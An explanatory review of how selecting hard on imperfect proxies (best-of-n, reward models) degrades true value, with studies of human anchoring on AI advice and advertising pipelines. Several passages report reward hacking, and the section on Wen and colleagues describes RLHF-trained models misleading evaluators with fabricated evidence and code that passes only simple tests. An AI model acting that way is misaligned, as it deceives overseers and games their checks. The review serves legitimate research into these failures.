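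Wahi recommends keeping one set of test cases untouched until the end, since even an overall score leaks information if it repeatedly affects which version survives or when work stops. New cases can show that a system has memorized the old ones, but any trick that fools the judge will still work if the same judge scores them. A second judge can expose the trick unless it shares the first judge's weakness. Wahi also describes planting a case whose official answer is deliberately wrong. A system that gives that answer may have seen the answer key, so a pass on that case is a reason to investigate.

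## What best-of-n experiments show about selecting hard on a proxy

Best-of-n lets researchers select harder on a proxy without changing anything else. The language model and the proxy stay the same, and only the number of draws rises. To measure how hard a procedure selects, researchers usually use the *KL divergence* between the outputs it returns and what the model produces on its own. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the model's probability of output $y$ and $\pi(y)$ is its probability after selection, then

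$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Each logarithm compares how likely an output is after selection with how likely it was before, and the sum averages these logarithms over the outputs that selection returns. Natural logarithms give the divergence in nats. For example, returning a random output from the top half makes each of those outputs twice as likely, so the divergence is $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats.

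For best-of-n, the divergence has a simple limit:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\le \log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

This is 1.40 nats for $n=10$ and 5.91 for $n=1{,}000$, so a hundred times as many draws gives only about four times the divergence. The formula comes from the distribution of the winner's percentile on the proxy. All $n$ draws fall below percentile $u$ with probability $u^n$, so the winner's percentile has density $nu^{n-1}$, and the average logarithm of that density is $\log n-(n-1)/n$.

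*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula, which researchers long treated as exact, is only an upper bound. For example, if a model outputs heads or tails with equal probability and the proxy prefers heads, even a million draws can only make heads certain, which is a KL divergence of 0.69 nats. The formula is close to exact when the model is unlikely to produce the same output twice, as with long text.

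### The 2022 overoptimization curve

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* was the first systematic study of how true value changes as this pressure rises. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements it needed, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true value. This "gold" model labelled pairs of responses, and the researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those labels. They then used a proxy to select responses by best-of-n and scored the selected responses with the gold model.

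With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the winners' average gold score fitted

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)$$

where zero is the average score without selection. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how fast selection improves the outputs at first, and $\beta$ sets how fast the improvement fades. The score peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$ and is back to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. If the peak came at $n=10$, all the improvement would be gone by about $n=740$. If it came at $n=1{,}000$, that would take about 50 billion draws.

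Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results up to $n=1{,}000$, and it still held at $n=60{,}000$, a divergence of about 10 nats. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$ and reached better gold scores. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from selection because its outputs were already better. Its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence as the smaller model's.

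Normally distributed proxy error that is unrelated to true value can't explain the decline, because the gold score would then keep rising, only more slowly than the proxy score. The researchers attribute the decline mostly to extremal Goodhart, in which hard selection finds outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy trained on data in which no answer was too long may have learned that longer answers are better.

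*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) later repeated the experiment under more realistic conditions. It used open models and flipped a quarter of the gold labels, because human raters agree with each other only about 60–75% of the time. It again found overoptimization, drawing up to 12,500 responses per prompt. Other researchers replaced the gold model with tasks whose answers a computer can check, which removes the risk of errors in the gold model.

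### When more draws make things worse

Let $Q(u)$ be the average true value of outputs at percentile $u$ on the proxy. The average true value of the best-of-n winner is then

$$V(n)=\int_0^1 Q(u)\,n u^{n-1}\,du$$

As $n$ grows, best-of-$n$ selects from an ever smaller group of top-scoring outputs. With 64 draws, about half the selected outputs come from the top 1%. A reward model can therefore score nearly all outputs accurately and still produce bad selections if its errors fall within that top group.

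Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe four patterns in how true value changes as $n$ grows. It can keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. They state a theorem that no other pattern is possible, but it is too general, because true value can also rise, fall and rise again. Suppose outputs are good if they score between the 90th and 99.9th percentiles on the proxy or in the top one in a million, and bad otherwise. The chance that the selected output is good is then 10% with one draw, 95% with 50, 1% with 10,000 and nearly 100% with ten million.

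Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove a version that avoids this problem, in which $V(n)$ can't change direction more often than $Q(u)$ does. Stopping adding draws once the average true value starts to fall is safe if $Q$ has a single peak, but can be too early if $Q$ has several.

They also found that current reward models fail in this way less often than one might expect from the 2022 curve. They tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task with checkable answers, using 32 responses per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top eighth of responses by proxy score were no worse than average. The six exceptions were all on a coding task. With one reward model, accuracy peaked at two draws and had fallen by 5.9 percentage points at 32. Three others lowered accuracy from the start, with losses of between 7.6 and 17.1 points.

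But results with 32 responses are weak evidence of what would happen with 1,000. A flaw confined to the top 0.1% of outputs affects about 3% of winners when each is chosen from 32 draws, compared with 63% when each is chosen from 1,000.

The format of a reward model's input can also affect whether accuracy falls as the number of draws grows. In another of Gui and colleagues' experiments, one reward model scored the same 256 answers to each of 500 maths problems in several formats. Accuracy peaked at 64 draws with no clear decline afterwards when the input included both the question and the answer, but with the answer alone it peaked at four draws and fell by 6.0 points by 256. The missing question may not have caused that fall, because hiding the question while keeping the usual chat format produced no clear decline.

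The researchers chose a limit on $n$ by measuring true value on half of the prompts, then tested the limit on the other half. For the six combinations with bad top scores, this raised accuracy by 9.2 points over always using 32 draws. Khalaf and colleagues propose a similar method, HedgeTune, which uses a sample of true scores to find the best setting. Both methods need some reliable judgement of true value, but only once, so people could provide it without reading every output.

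### Why heavy-tailed errors are worse

An error distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows why heavy tails matter, using a proxy score that equals true value plus an independent error.

Suppose true value is normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and a draft has a proxy score of 10. If the error has the same distribution, the draft's expected true value is 5, half its score. If the error instead follows a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has heavy tails, a score of 10 is far more likely to come from an ordinary draft with a huge error than from an extraordinarily good draft. The expected true value is then only about 0.4, and it falls to about 0.04 for a score of 100, so selecting harder eventually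 does no better than picking at random.

Gui and colleagues work out what happens between these cases when true value has a maximum. With normal errors, the winners' average true value approaches that maximum as $n$ grows. With errors from a Laplace distribution, whose tails fall off exponentially, it levels off above the average for a random output. With heavy-tailed errors, it returns to the random-output average.

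Selection can make the winner worse than a random output in the long run when the proxy is noisier on bad outputs than on good ones, even if its errors are normally distributed. The independent errors described above don't have this effect. Suppose good outputs score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and bad outputs score 0 with a standard deviation of 2. A score of 6 is five standard deviations above average for a good output but only three for a bad one. If the two kinds are equally common, an output with that score is about 1,500 times as likely to be bad as good.

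Heavy tails also weaken the KL penalty that developers use in training. If the one-in-a-million adversarial sentence from the earlier example had a proxy score of 1,000 and the average were zero, a model that learned to produce it 1% of the time would raise its average proxy score by 10 while diverging from the original model by only 0.08 nats. If the sentence scored 5, the same change would raise the average by only 0.05.

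The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed mostly light-tailed. One gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 responses from a language model, and a deliberate search for high-scoring text found nothing extreme enough to cause the problem. The results for random text were less clear for that reward model. The researchers also expect that real errors often depend on true value, a case their guarantees for light tails do not cover.

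### Pessimistic and soft selection

A developer can also draw many outputs without simply taking the highest score. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse the choice in terms of *coverage*, meaning how readily the model produces good outputs. If there is one best answer and the model gives it once in 50 attempts, the coverage coefficient $C$ is 50. Let $\varepsilon$ be the proxy's root-mean-square error on the model's ordinary outputs. If scores run from 0 to 1 and $n$ is large enough, best-of-n falls short of the best answer by at most about

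$$\frac{C\log(1/\varepsilon)}{n}+\varepsilon\sqrt n$$

up to constant factors. The first term falls as more draws make a good output more likely to appear. The second rises because best-of-n can make an output up to $n$ times as likely as before. If the outputs with large errors are the ones it favours, the mean squared error among winners can be up to $n\varepsilon^2$. There are cases where the loss really does grow this way.

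Their alternative uses *pessimism*, which means giving less weight to high scores that may be wrong. It picks outputs that score above a cutoff, with probability proportional to how far they exceed it, whereas a quantilizer treats all outputs above its cutoff alike. Both methods limit how much more likely any output can become, however many outputs the developer draws.

The researchers tested this with 8,192 draws per problem. On primary-school maths problems, best-of-n with the weakest of four reward models made a small language model 5.6% less accurate than with no selection, while the pessimistic method made it 0.9% more accurate. With the largest reward model, best-of-n improved accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic method by 12.4%. The comparison somewhat favours the pessimistic method, because they tuned its main setting but kept the number of draws for best-of-n fixed. Even so, many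 of the differences were not statistically significant.

Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data, each from a different random starting point. Scoring each response by the lowest of its five ratings removed overoptimization from best-of-n, as did subtracting a penalty for disagreement among the models. With noisy labels, the ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 75% over a single reward model. Averaging the five ratings still led to overoptimization in that case, because one very high rating can raise the average. None of these methods can catch an error that all five models make.

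In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) penalize responses that look unfamiliar. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. The network predicts badly on unusual responses, so they subtract its prediction error from the reward. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th.

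The table gives accuracy on three sets of problems, first at the best number of draws and then at 512 draws:

| Problems | Reward model alone | Reward minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary-school maths | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| Competition maths | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| Varied hard reasoning | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

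The researchers trained the network only on the primary-school problems. On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar-looking response worked best. So if a proxy is bad enough, a second score should replace it rather than just correct it. Selecting for familiarity has a drawback for the shop, though, because its best advertisement might look unlike the others.

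*Soft best-of-n*, the method in the earlier robot example, is simpler. A higher score only makes an output more likely to be chosen, so a single inflated score doesn't decide the result. In a test by Khalaf and colleagues, the proxy was exactly right except on its top 5% of responses, where higher scores meant lower true value. When selecting from about 50 or more responses, well-tuned soft best-of-n improved average true value by 10% over ordinary best-of-n. If a proxy is always wrong, the best setting is to ignore its scores.

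The robot experiments in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* also tested ordinary best-of-n. A simulator predicted what each candidate action would do, and the researchers compared a perfect simulator with flawed ones that they had deliberately made get some predictions wrong. Across 60 test cases, going from one candidate to 75 raised safe task completion from 43.8% to 47.0% with the flawed simulators and to 49.8% with the perfect one. Safety violations fell from 10.3% to 9.1% with the flawed simulators and to 4.5% with the perfect one.

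So selection helped on average even with a flawed proxy, but not on every task. When the robot had to hand over a can of soda, success fell from 50% with five candidates to 10% with 75. Each figure comes from ten attempts, and the researchers chose this task because it showed a strong effect.

### How order changes the pressure from the proxy

These results allow a comparison of the two orders. Suppose a model writes 1,000 ads, one judge shortlists ten, and the other picks one. The following figures are derived, not measured, and assume that each judge scores each ad independently of the other ads.

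If people filter first, the proxy chooses from ten approved ads. Compared with a random pick from those ten, it can make any ad at most ten times as likely to win, and its divergence is at most 1.40 nats. This is the same selection pressure as best-of-ten, even though the model wrote 1,000 ads.

If the proxy goes first and keeps ten of 1,000 ads, an ad picked at random from its shortlist can be up to 100 times as likely as under the model alone. The divergence from the model is about 4.3 nats. People then choose among ads that all have high proxy scores, so they can reject a flawed ad only if they notice the flaw and the shortlist contains something better.

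If human and proxy scores are unrelated, the order changes how much selection pressure each applies but not the total, which is about 5.7 nats. When people go first, their choices account for 4.3 nats and the proxy's for 1.4, and these shares are reversed when the proxy goes first.

A rare flaw shows what this means in practice. Suppose one ad in 10,000 has a serious flaw. A judge who is attracted to the flaw gives the ad top marks, and a judge who isn't attracted scores it like any other ad. The chance of running a flawed ad is then roughly:

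| Who is attracted to the flaw | People first | Proxy first |
|---|---|---|
| Neither judge | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Only the proxy | 0.1% | 1% |
| Only the people | 1% | 0.1% |
| Both judges | 9.5% | 9.5% |

Putting people first cuts the risk from the proxy's errors tenfold and raises the risk from human errors tenfold. If people and the proxy share the same error, changing the order doesn't help. If people also reject nine in ten of the flawed ads they see, the risk in the second row falls to 0.01% with people first and 0.1% with the proxy first.

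The advantage also depends on the length of the shortlist. Suppose $k$ of $n$ ads reach the second judge and a fraction $e$ have a flaw that attracts only the proxy. The risk of choosing a flawed ad is about $ke$ if people judge first and $(n/k)e$ if the proxy does, as long as both are small. These risks are equal when $k=\sqrt n$, or about 32 ads out of 1,000. With a shortlist of 100 and $e=0.01\%$, the risk would be 1% if people judge first and 0.1% if the proxy does.

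With a shortlist of ten, increasing the number of ads drawn from 1,000 to 10,000 leaves the risk from this flaw at 0.1% when people filter first, but raises it from 1% to about 10% when the proxy selects first.

These calculations don't show where the overoptimization curve would peak for approved ads. Gao and colleagues' values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ came from unscreened outputs and may not apply. Human screening might remove the strange outputs on which the proxy's errors are largest. If so, the error could become less heavy-tailed, and it could be safe to use the proxy to select from more ads. But screening also leaves ads of more similar quality, so error may account for more of the difference in their proxy scores.

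### Experiments with a second judge

None of these experiments had people judge outputs before or after the proxy, but some work comes close. *Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2025) studies a procedure that draws $N$ answers, submits the $k$ with the highest proxy scores and counts only the best of those. This is equivalent to filtering by proxy first and then having a perfect judge pick the final answer.

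Even then, the proxy can cause harm by leaving every good answer off the shortlist. In the worst case, the loss grows at least in proportion to $\varepsilon\sqrt{N/k}$ until it reaches a ceiling. The ratio $N/k$, which also limits how much more likely the proxy can make an output, is 100 when 1,000 answers are cut to ten. A shortlist of ten with a perfect judge therefore lowers this worst-case figure by a factor of about three compared with submitting only the top answer.

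Di and colleagues then filter the answers before applying the proxy, keeping only those the model gives often. This works because a proxy with a small average error can't be very wrong about common answers. If an answer has probability $p$, the proxy's error on it is at most $\varepsilon/\sqrt p$. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, the error is at most 0.16 for an answer the model gives a tenth of the time, while an answer it gives once in 10,000 attempts could have any error. With the filter, the worst-case loss no longer grows with $N$. The method also beat ordinary best-of-n and majority voting in experiments on maths problems.

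This is evidence for screening before selecting on the proxy, although the screen was a count of repeated answers, not a human judgement. Counting repeats suits maths problems, where many attempts reach the same answer, better than advertisements, where nearly every draft is different.

In the robot experiments, the researchers tried a less successful screen, which removed every action that the simulator predicted to be unsafe. They then chose the remaining action with the highest score for progress on the task. When the simulator's predictions of object positions were noisy, the number of unsafe actions chosen still rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75 candidates. The filter and the score relied on the same faulty predictions, so a larger search found more actions that looked safe and useful but weren't. A human screen would do better only if people noticed dangers that the simulator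 missed.

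## How well people judge candidates a machine has prepared

When the program passes ten drafts to the shop's staff, the result depends on how well the staff judge those ten. The two-lists model mostly assumed that the staff judge these drafts as well as any others, but three things could make their judgment less useful. The staff may anchor on the program's scores, starting from those scores and adjusting too little. The drafts may be so alike that choosing among them makes little difference. Or someone may have optimized the drafts to win the staff's approval. Hiding the scores would prevent anchoring, but it wouldn't make the drafts more varied or less misleading.

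### Seeing the machine's opinion first

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested the timing of AI advice on 19 veterinary radiologists. Each radiologist examined the same 40 X-rays of dogs and marked which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven, the advice-first group, saw an AI tool's verdicts together with the X-ray. The other eight, the judge-first group, recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the verdicts and could then revise it.

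Final diagnoses matched the AI's verdicts on 91% of findings in the advice-first group and 89% in the judge-first group. The gap was wider for findings the AI flagged as present. The advice-first group accepted 71% of these, and the judge-first group accepted 65%.

The clearest sign of anchoring appears at the AI's cut-off. The tool put a red triangle beside a finding when its confidence was at least 60%. In the advice-first group, radiologists marked 20% of the findings just below the cut-off as present and 48% of those just above it, a rise of 28 points. In the judge-first group, the figures were 25% and 40%. That group rarely revised a diagnosis, so most of its 15-point rise probably reflects real differences between the X-rays. The extra 13 points in the advice-first group look like the effect of the triangle.

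Accuracy was 91% in the advice-first group and 90% in the judge-first group, while the AI alone scored 94%. These figures are not very informative, because only 7% of findings were present, so a radiologist who marked everything absent would have scored 93%. The results for findings on which experts usually agree are more useful. On those, the advice-first group was more accurate than the judge-first group when the AI was right (96% against 94%) and less accurate when the AI was wrong (62% against 66%). With so few radiologists, these gaps are uncertain, but they suggest that early advice helps when it is right and hurts when it is wrong.

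Judging first also had a drawback. The judge-first group changed only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, or about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI, even though the AI performed better than they did. The shop would lose less by hiding its program's scores, because the program has already used them to choose the ten drafts.

Experiments with doctors also leave it unclear whether an AI should offer its diagnosis before or after the doctor's. In the preprint *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 clinicians a customized chatbot that offered its diagnosis either before or after theirs. Clinicians scored 9.9 percentage points higher than with conventional resources when the chatbot's diagnosis came first and 6.8 points higher when it came second, but the difference between the two orders was not statistically significant.

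The chatbot also anchored on the clinicians' diagnoses. The Brighter Side News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* reports that, in a sample of 58 cases from the trial, the AI's output fully overlapped with the clinician's three initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when it went second, despite instructions to reason independently, compared with 3% when it went first. A human-first pipeline could lose its second opinion in the same way if the optimizer is a language model that reads the staff's comments, but not if it is a click predictor that sees only the drafts.

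Moving towards a machine's estimate can improve a person's answer, because averaging two independent estimates cancels some of the error in each. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts gave roughly equal weight to the AI's estimate and their own earlier one. But they moved towards the AI's estimate whether this improved their answer or made it worse, and the effect seemed stronger under time pressure.

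Advice can also make people less willing to reject every option. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with no money at stake declined to answer 35% of the time without advice and 1% of the time with AI advice. The share of correct answers was 27% without advice and 7% with it. When people with advice were paid for accuracy, they still declined only 7% of the time. Staff who are allowed to turn down all ten drafts might therefore seldom do so once the program has recommended one.

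### Keeping the two judgements independent

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, compared giving people AI advice with a procedure in which a person and an AI each decide without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. This procedure did better than AI advice in every dataset the researchers examined. They attribute the result to people's limited ability to tell correct from incorrect advice.

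An invented example shows how well a person taking an AI's advice must tell its right answers from its wrong ones to match a procedure in which a person and the AI answer separately and a second person settles their disagreements. Suppose each person answers 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly and the AI 80%, with independent errors. The first person and the AI agree on the right answer 56% of the time and disagree 38% of the time. The second person settles 70% of the disagreements correctly, which brings the total to 82.6%. A person who took the AI's advice and accepted 90% of its correct answers would have to reject at least 53% of its wrong ones to do as well. When the first person and the AI answer separately, it makes no difference which of them goes first.

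Spotting wrong advice also takes effort, which people may stop making when the machine is good. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes Ethan Mollick's account of an experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua asked 181 recruiters to judge the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants. According to Mollick, recruiters with a high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with a poor AI or none.

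Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon's research on why paying people to stay alert becomes more expensive as AI becomes more reliable. If one in a hundred of the program's drafts is bad, staff who approve every draft without reading it will be right 99% of the time, and a manager who sees only results will struggle to tell them from careful readers.

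### Recommendations with written reasons

*The Narrative AI Advantage?*, by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, studied deference in a competition for health projects run by MIT Solve, which funds social enterprises. 228 people were each asked to pass or fail some of 48 entries. Each person worked under two of three conditions: alone, with a recommendation from the language model GPT-4, or with a recommendation and a written rationale.

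| | Alone | Recommendation only | Recommendation with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with GPT-4 | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| Entries passed | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| Passed when GPT-4 advised failing on objective grounds | 41% | 18% | 21% |
| Passed when GPT-4 advised failing on subjective grounds | 76% | 56% | 45% |

The objective grounds included whether a project had reached the prototype stage, and the subjective ones included whether an entry was good enough to be worth a reviewer's time. Adding reasons to a recommendation made no clear difference on objective grounds, where screeners could check the facts themselves. On subjective grounds, adding reasons increased the recommendation's effect by about 11 points, and experts deferred about as much as non-experts.

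Some of this deference may have suited the organizers, who wanted to remove more than half of the entries. The researchers had set GPT-4's bar accordingly, while unaided screeners let most entries through. It is less clear whether the AI's help led to better choices. In the first version of the study, outside judges rated the chosen entries, and only screeners given recommendations without reasons did better than unaided screeners. In a later version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), both groups with AI did better than unaided screeners. Neither version found that reasons improved quality, and according to the later one, they may lead people to reject promising but unconventional ideas. If the shop shows its staff the program's scores, it has little reason to add a paragraph defending each one.

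### Too little to choose between

Staff with sound judgement will still achieve little if the ten drafts are nearly the same. The earlier comparison of two near-copies with two unrelated drafts extends to longer lists. If the part of each draft's value that the program can't score, but the staff judge perfectly, has a standard deviation of one and correlates at $\rho$ between any two drafts, choosing the best of $k$ gains on average

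$$\sqrt{1-\rho}\;m_k$$

where $m_k$ is again the expected maximum of $k$ standard normal draws. With ten unrelated drafts the gain is 1.54. It falls to 1.09 at a correlation of 0.5 and to 0.49 at 0.9, which is less than the 0.56 from two unrelated drafts.

Using AI to prepare candidates can make them less varied. Human-AI Coevolution, a research catalogue, summarizes an experiment in which people working with AI produced 50% more ads per worker, with better text but less variety. The summary doesn't measure how much the lost variety harmed anyone choosing among the ads. Having people filter before the automated selection wouldn't restore that variety if one model had written all the drafts.

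### Candidates optimized to persuade

Ignoring the scores could help anchored staff recover their judgement, but it wouldn't help if the drafts themselves were misleading, as in Armstrong's marketing worlds. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether ordinary training on human feedback can produce misleading candidates in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024).

The researchers used two tasks. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, who could consult the passage, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, a model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

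The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, once with a reward model built from judgements of similar arguments and once with a reward model built from general chatbot preferences. For programming, they rewarded passing the two simplest available tests, because a pilot had shown that people mostly wrote simple tests. They then compared evaluators' verdicts on outputs from before and after training:

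| Task and reward | Wrong verdicts, before → after | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 points, while the models became hardly any more accurate. In the first row, the readers ended up worse than a coin toss. Approval also became weaker evidence that a program worked. Even if the students had accepted every working program, their approval would have multiplied the odds of that by at most about 3.4 before training and 2.1 after.

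The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness doesn't explain the change. The trained model wrote tangled code that was hard to read but passed those tests. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program. On the questions, the trained model made up more convincing evidence and gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers.

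The people who gave these verdicts had no part in the training, but the model still misled them because it had adapted to a reward that shared their weaknesses. So a reviewer whom the shop keeps away from training may be a poor held-out check if the training reward came from people who make the same mistakes. When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

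The study covered two tasks, one level of evaluator skill and simple right-or-wrong verdicts. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR Blogposts), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll re-examined the code and found a more serious problem. During training, the software cut passages of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. They estimate that this removed the information needed to answer 86–88% of the questions. The reward models never received the passage, so they could reward plausible arguments but could not check them.

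The three researchers reran the general-reward version with full passages, a newer model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original set-up. With the newer model but the passages still cut as before, accuracy barely improved, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The researchers did not repeat the human evaluations or rerun the other two versions. In the programming task, the software had cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, and a tight limit on output length may have encouraged dense code. The original team replied that limited information was part of the design, because real reviewers can't check everything.

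So the 2024 results are weak evidence about well-run training, but better evidence about training in which the reward can't reflect the truth. The shop is closer to the second case because its staff can't see future sales. A program trained on their approvals would learn what they like, whether or not it sells.

Later work is consistent with this but doesn't settle the question. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions to twelve open models. The rate of invented citations was 4.8% for models trained only to predict text and 56.7% for models trained further as assistants. A simple scorer based only on surface features of citations rated the assistants' answers higher 86% of the time, mostly because they contained more citations. The study used no human judges, and Naboulsi concludes that the reward may be the cause but that plain instruction-following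 could also explain the results. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training on feedback raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%, but also made empty rhetoric and unverified claims more common.

Persuasive machines can also help people judge. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people answered quiz questions while a persuader steered them towards right or wrong answers. The odds of a correct answer were about 2.5 times as high under truthful persuasion as under deceptive persuasion when the persuaders were paid humans, and about 4.6 times as high when they were language models. The effect on people's judgment depends on whether the proposer is rewarded for a correct choice or only for approval.

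Employers face a similar problem when applicants use AI to write to them. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* shows that applicants' access to AI can either increase or reduce an evaluator's mistakes. If AI makes weak applicants' letters as good as strong applicants', the evaluator can't use the letters to tell them apart. If it improves the strong applicants' letters more, screening gets easier.

### A better automated first stage

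People don't always do badly with machine-made shortlists. In *Better Together*, Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned about 37,000 applicants for a junior software job to two pipelines. In one, a program scored applicants' résumés, and recruiters chose finalists from the scored applications. In the other, an AI system interviewed applicants, and recruiters chose finalists using its reports. Human interviewers then assessed 35 finalists from each pipeline without knowing which pipeline each had come from. They passed 19 finalists from the AI interview pipeline (54%) and 12 from the résumé pipeline (34%).

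With so few finalists, the 20-point gap has a standard error of 12 points, so chance could explain it. Adjusting for applicants' characteristics raises the estimate to 26 points, with the same standard error. Two of the researchers are affiliated with micro1, which makes the interviewing system. The outcome is also another human judgement, not job performance, though finalists from the AI interviews were 17 points more likely to report a new job elsewhere within five months.

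The AI interview probably helped by collecting information that a résumé lacks. The résumé program gave about 1,400 applicants the same top score, so recruiters could not use the score to rank them. Among applicants who took the AI interview, the system rated about 21% as unfamiliar with a required skill they had claimed. Motivation may also have played a part, since only 24% of those invited completed the interview. The trial does not show whether order matters, because software came first and people chose last in both pipelines.

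### The missing test of order

None of these studies compares human shortlisting followed by machine selection with the reverse order on the same candidates. The trial by Everett and colleagues comes closest, but it varied only who gave an opinion first, and the clinician always made the final diagnosis. Innovation Growth Lab's *Zooming In or Panning Out?* describes a pilot that tests whether to show AI recommendations on novelty and feasibility together or in stages. The pilot doesn't vary the order of the judges, and the description gives no results.

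A direct test would have to be large. In the earlier two-lists example with judges of unequal accuracy, letting the better judge choose last raised the success rate from 71.4% to 74.3%. An experiment would need about 3,700 separate selections in each order to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap. In the earlier example of a rare flaw that raises only the proxy's score, the risk is 0.1% when people go first and 1% when the proxy does. Detecting that difference would take fewer selections, but more than a thousand in each order. In the human-first pipeline, people would have to read all 1,000 ads for each selection.

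## Advertising creatives and headlines

Advertising pipelines today usually alternate between human and automated stages several times, and the selection criterion can change from one stage to the next.

### Meta's Text Generation tool

An advertiser who uses Meta's Text Generation tool chooses up to five versions of an ad, which may include a language model's suggestions. Meta's delivery system then favours the versions that perform best with users. The pipeline is human-last if it ends with the advertiser's choice, and human-first if it starts with that choice and ends with delivery.

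*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* describes AdLlama, a model that Meta researchers trained to write ads that people click. They first trained a reward model on about 7 million pairs of human-written ads that differed only in their main text, counting the ad with the higher click-through rate as better. On new pairs, the reward model identified the better ad about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers then trained the language model to write text that the reward model scored highly.

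With too much training, AdLlama's reward kept rising while its text became irrelevant or repetitive, a problem called overoptimization. The researchers chose which saved version to use based on a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small set of human ratings.

They then ran a ten-week trial with 34,849 US advertisers, randomly giving each one either AdLlama or an earlier model that only imitated good ads. Click-through rates were 6.7% higher with AdLlama, at about 3.3% compared with 3.1%. The 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from roughly 0.7% to 13%, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations, but not more ads.

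The researchers take the extra variations as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions. But more variations also give the delivery system more to choose from, so some of the extra clicks may come from selection rather than better writing. The trial compared whole pipelines, so it can't separate the two effects. It also measured clicks, which the researchers call a proxy for purchases.

AdLlama's training adapted it to users' clicks but took no account of which suggestions advertisers accept, so advertisers' choices remained a fairly independent check. The researchers suggest that a future version could give more weight to text that advertisers are likely to select. That might make the tool more useful, but it would also make advertisers' approval weaker evidence that an ad is sound.

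### Many drafts and one noisy predictor

The other Meta pipeline, from Lee and colleagues, also starts with a human draft. A language model writes five variants of it, and a predictor trained on past experiments ranks them. Given the ranking, the language model writes five more, and the predictor picks the best of the ten. After many such runs, people review the resulting texts and a live test selects among them.

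The main experiment tested 50 versions of a promotional email on 5.1 million recipients. People wrote ten of them, and the other 40 were AI-refined. The best AI-refined version had an open rate 45.1% higher than the best human-written version. In two smaller experiments, on a push notification and another email, the gaps were 46.7% and 36.2%.

Part of the advantage probably comes from there being more AI texts. If the human and AI texts were equally good on average, with normally distributed quality, the best of the 40 AI texts would be expected to be 2.16 standard deviations above average, and the best of the ten human texts 1.54. The top six texts were all AI-refined, but that would happen about 24% of the time if authorship made no difference. The advantage is still useful to an advertiser, because a language model can write 40 drafts very cheaply.

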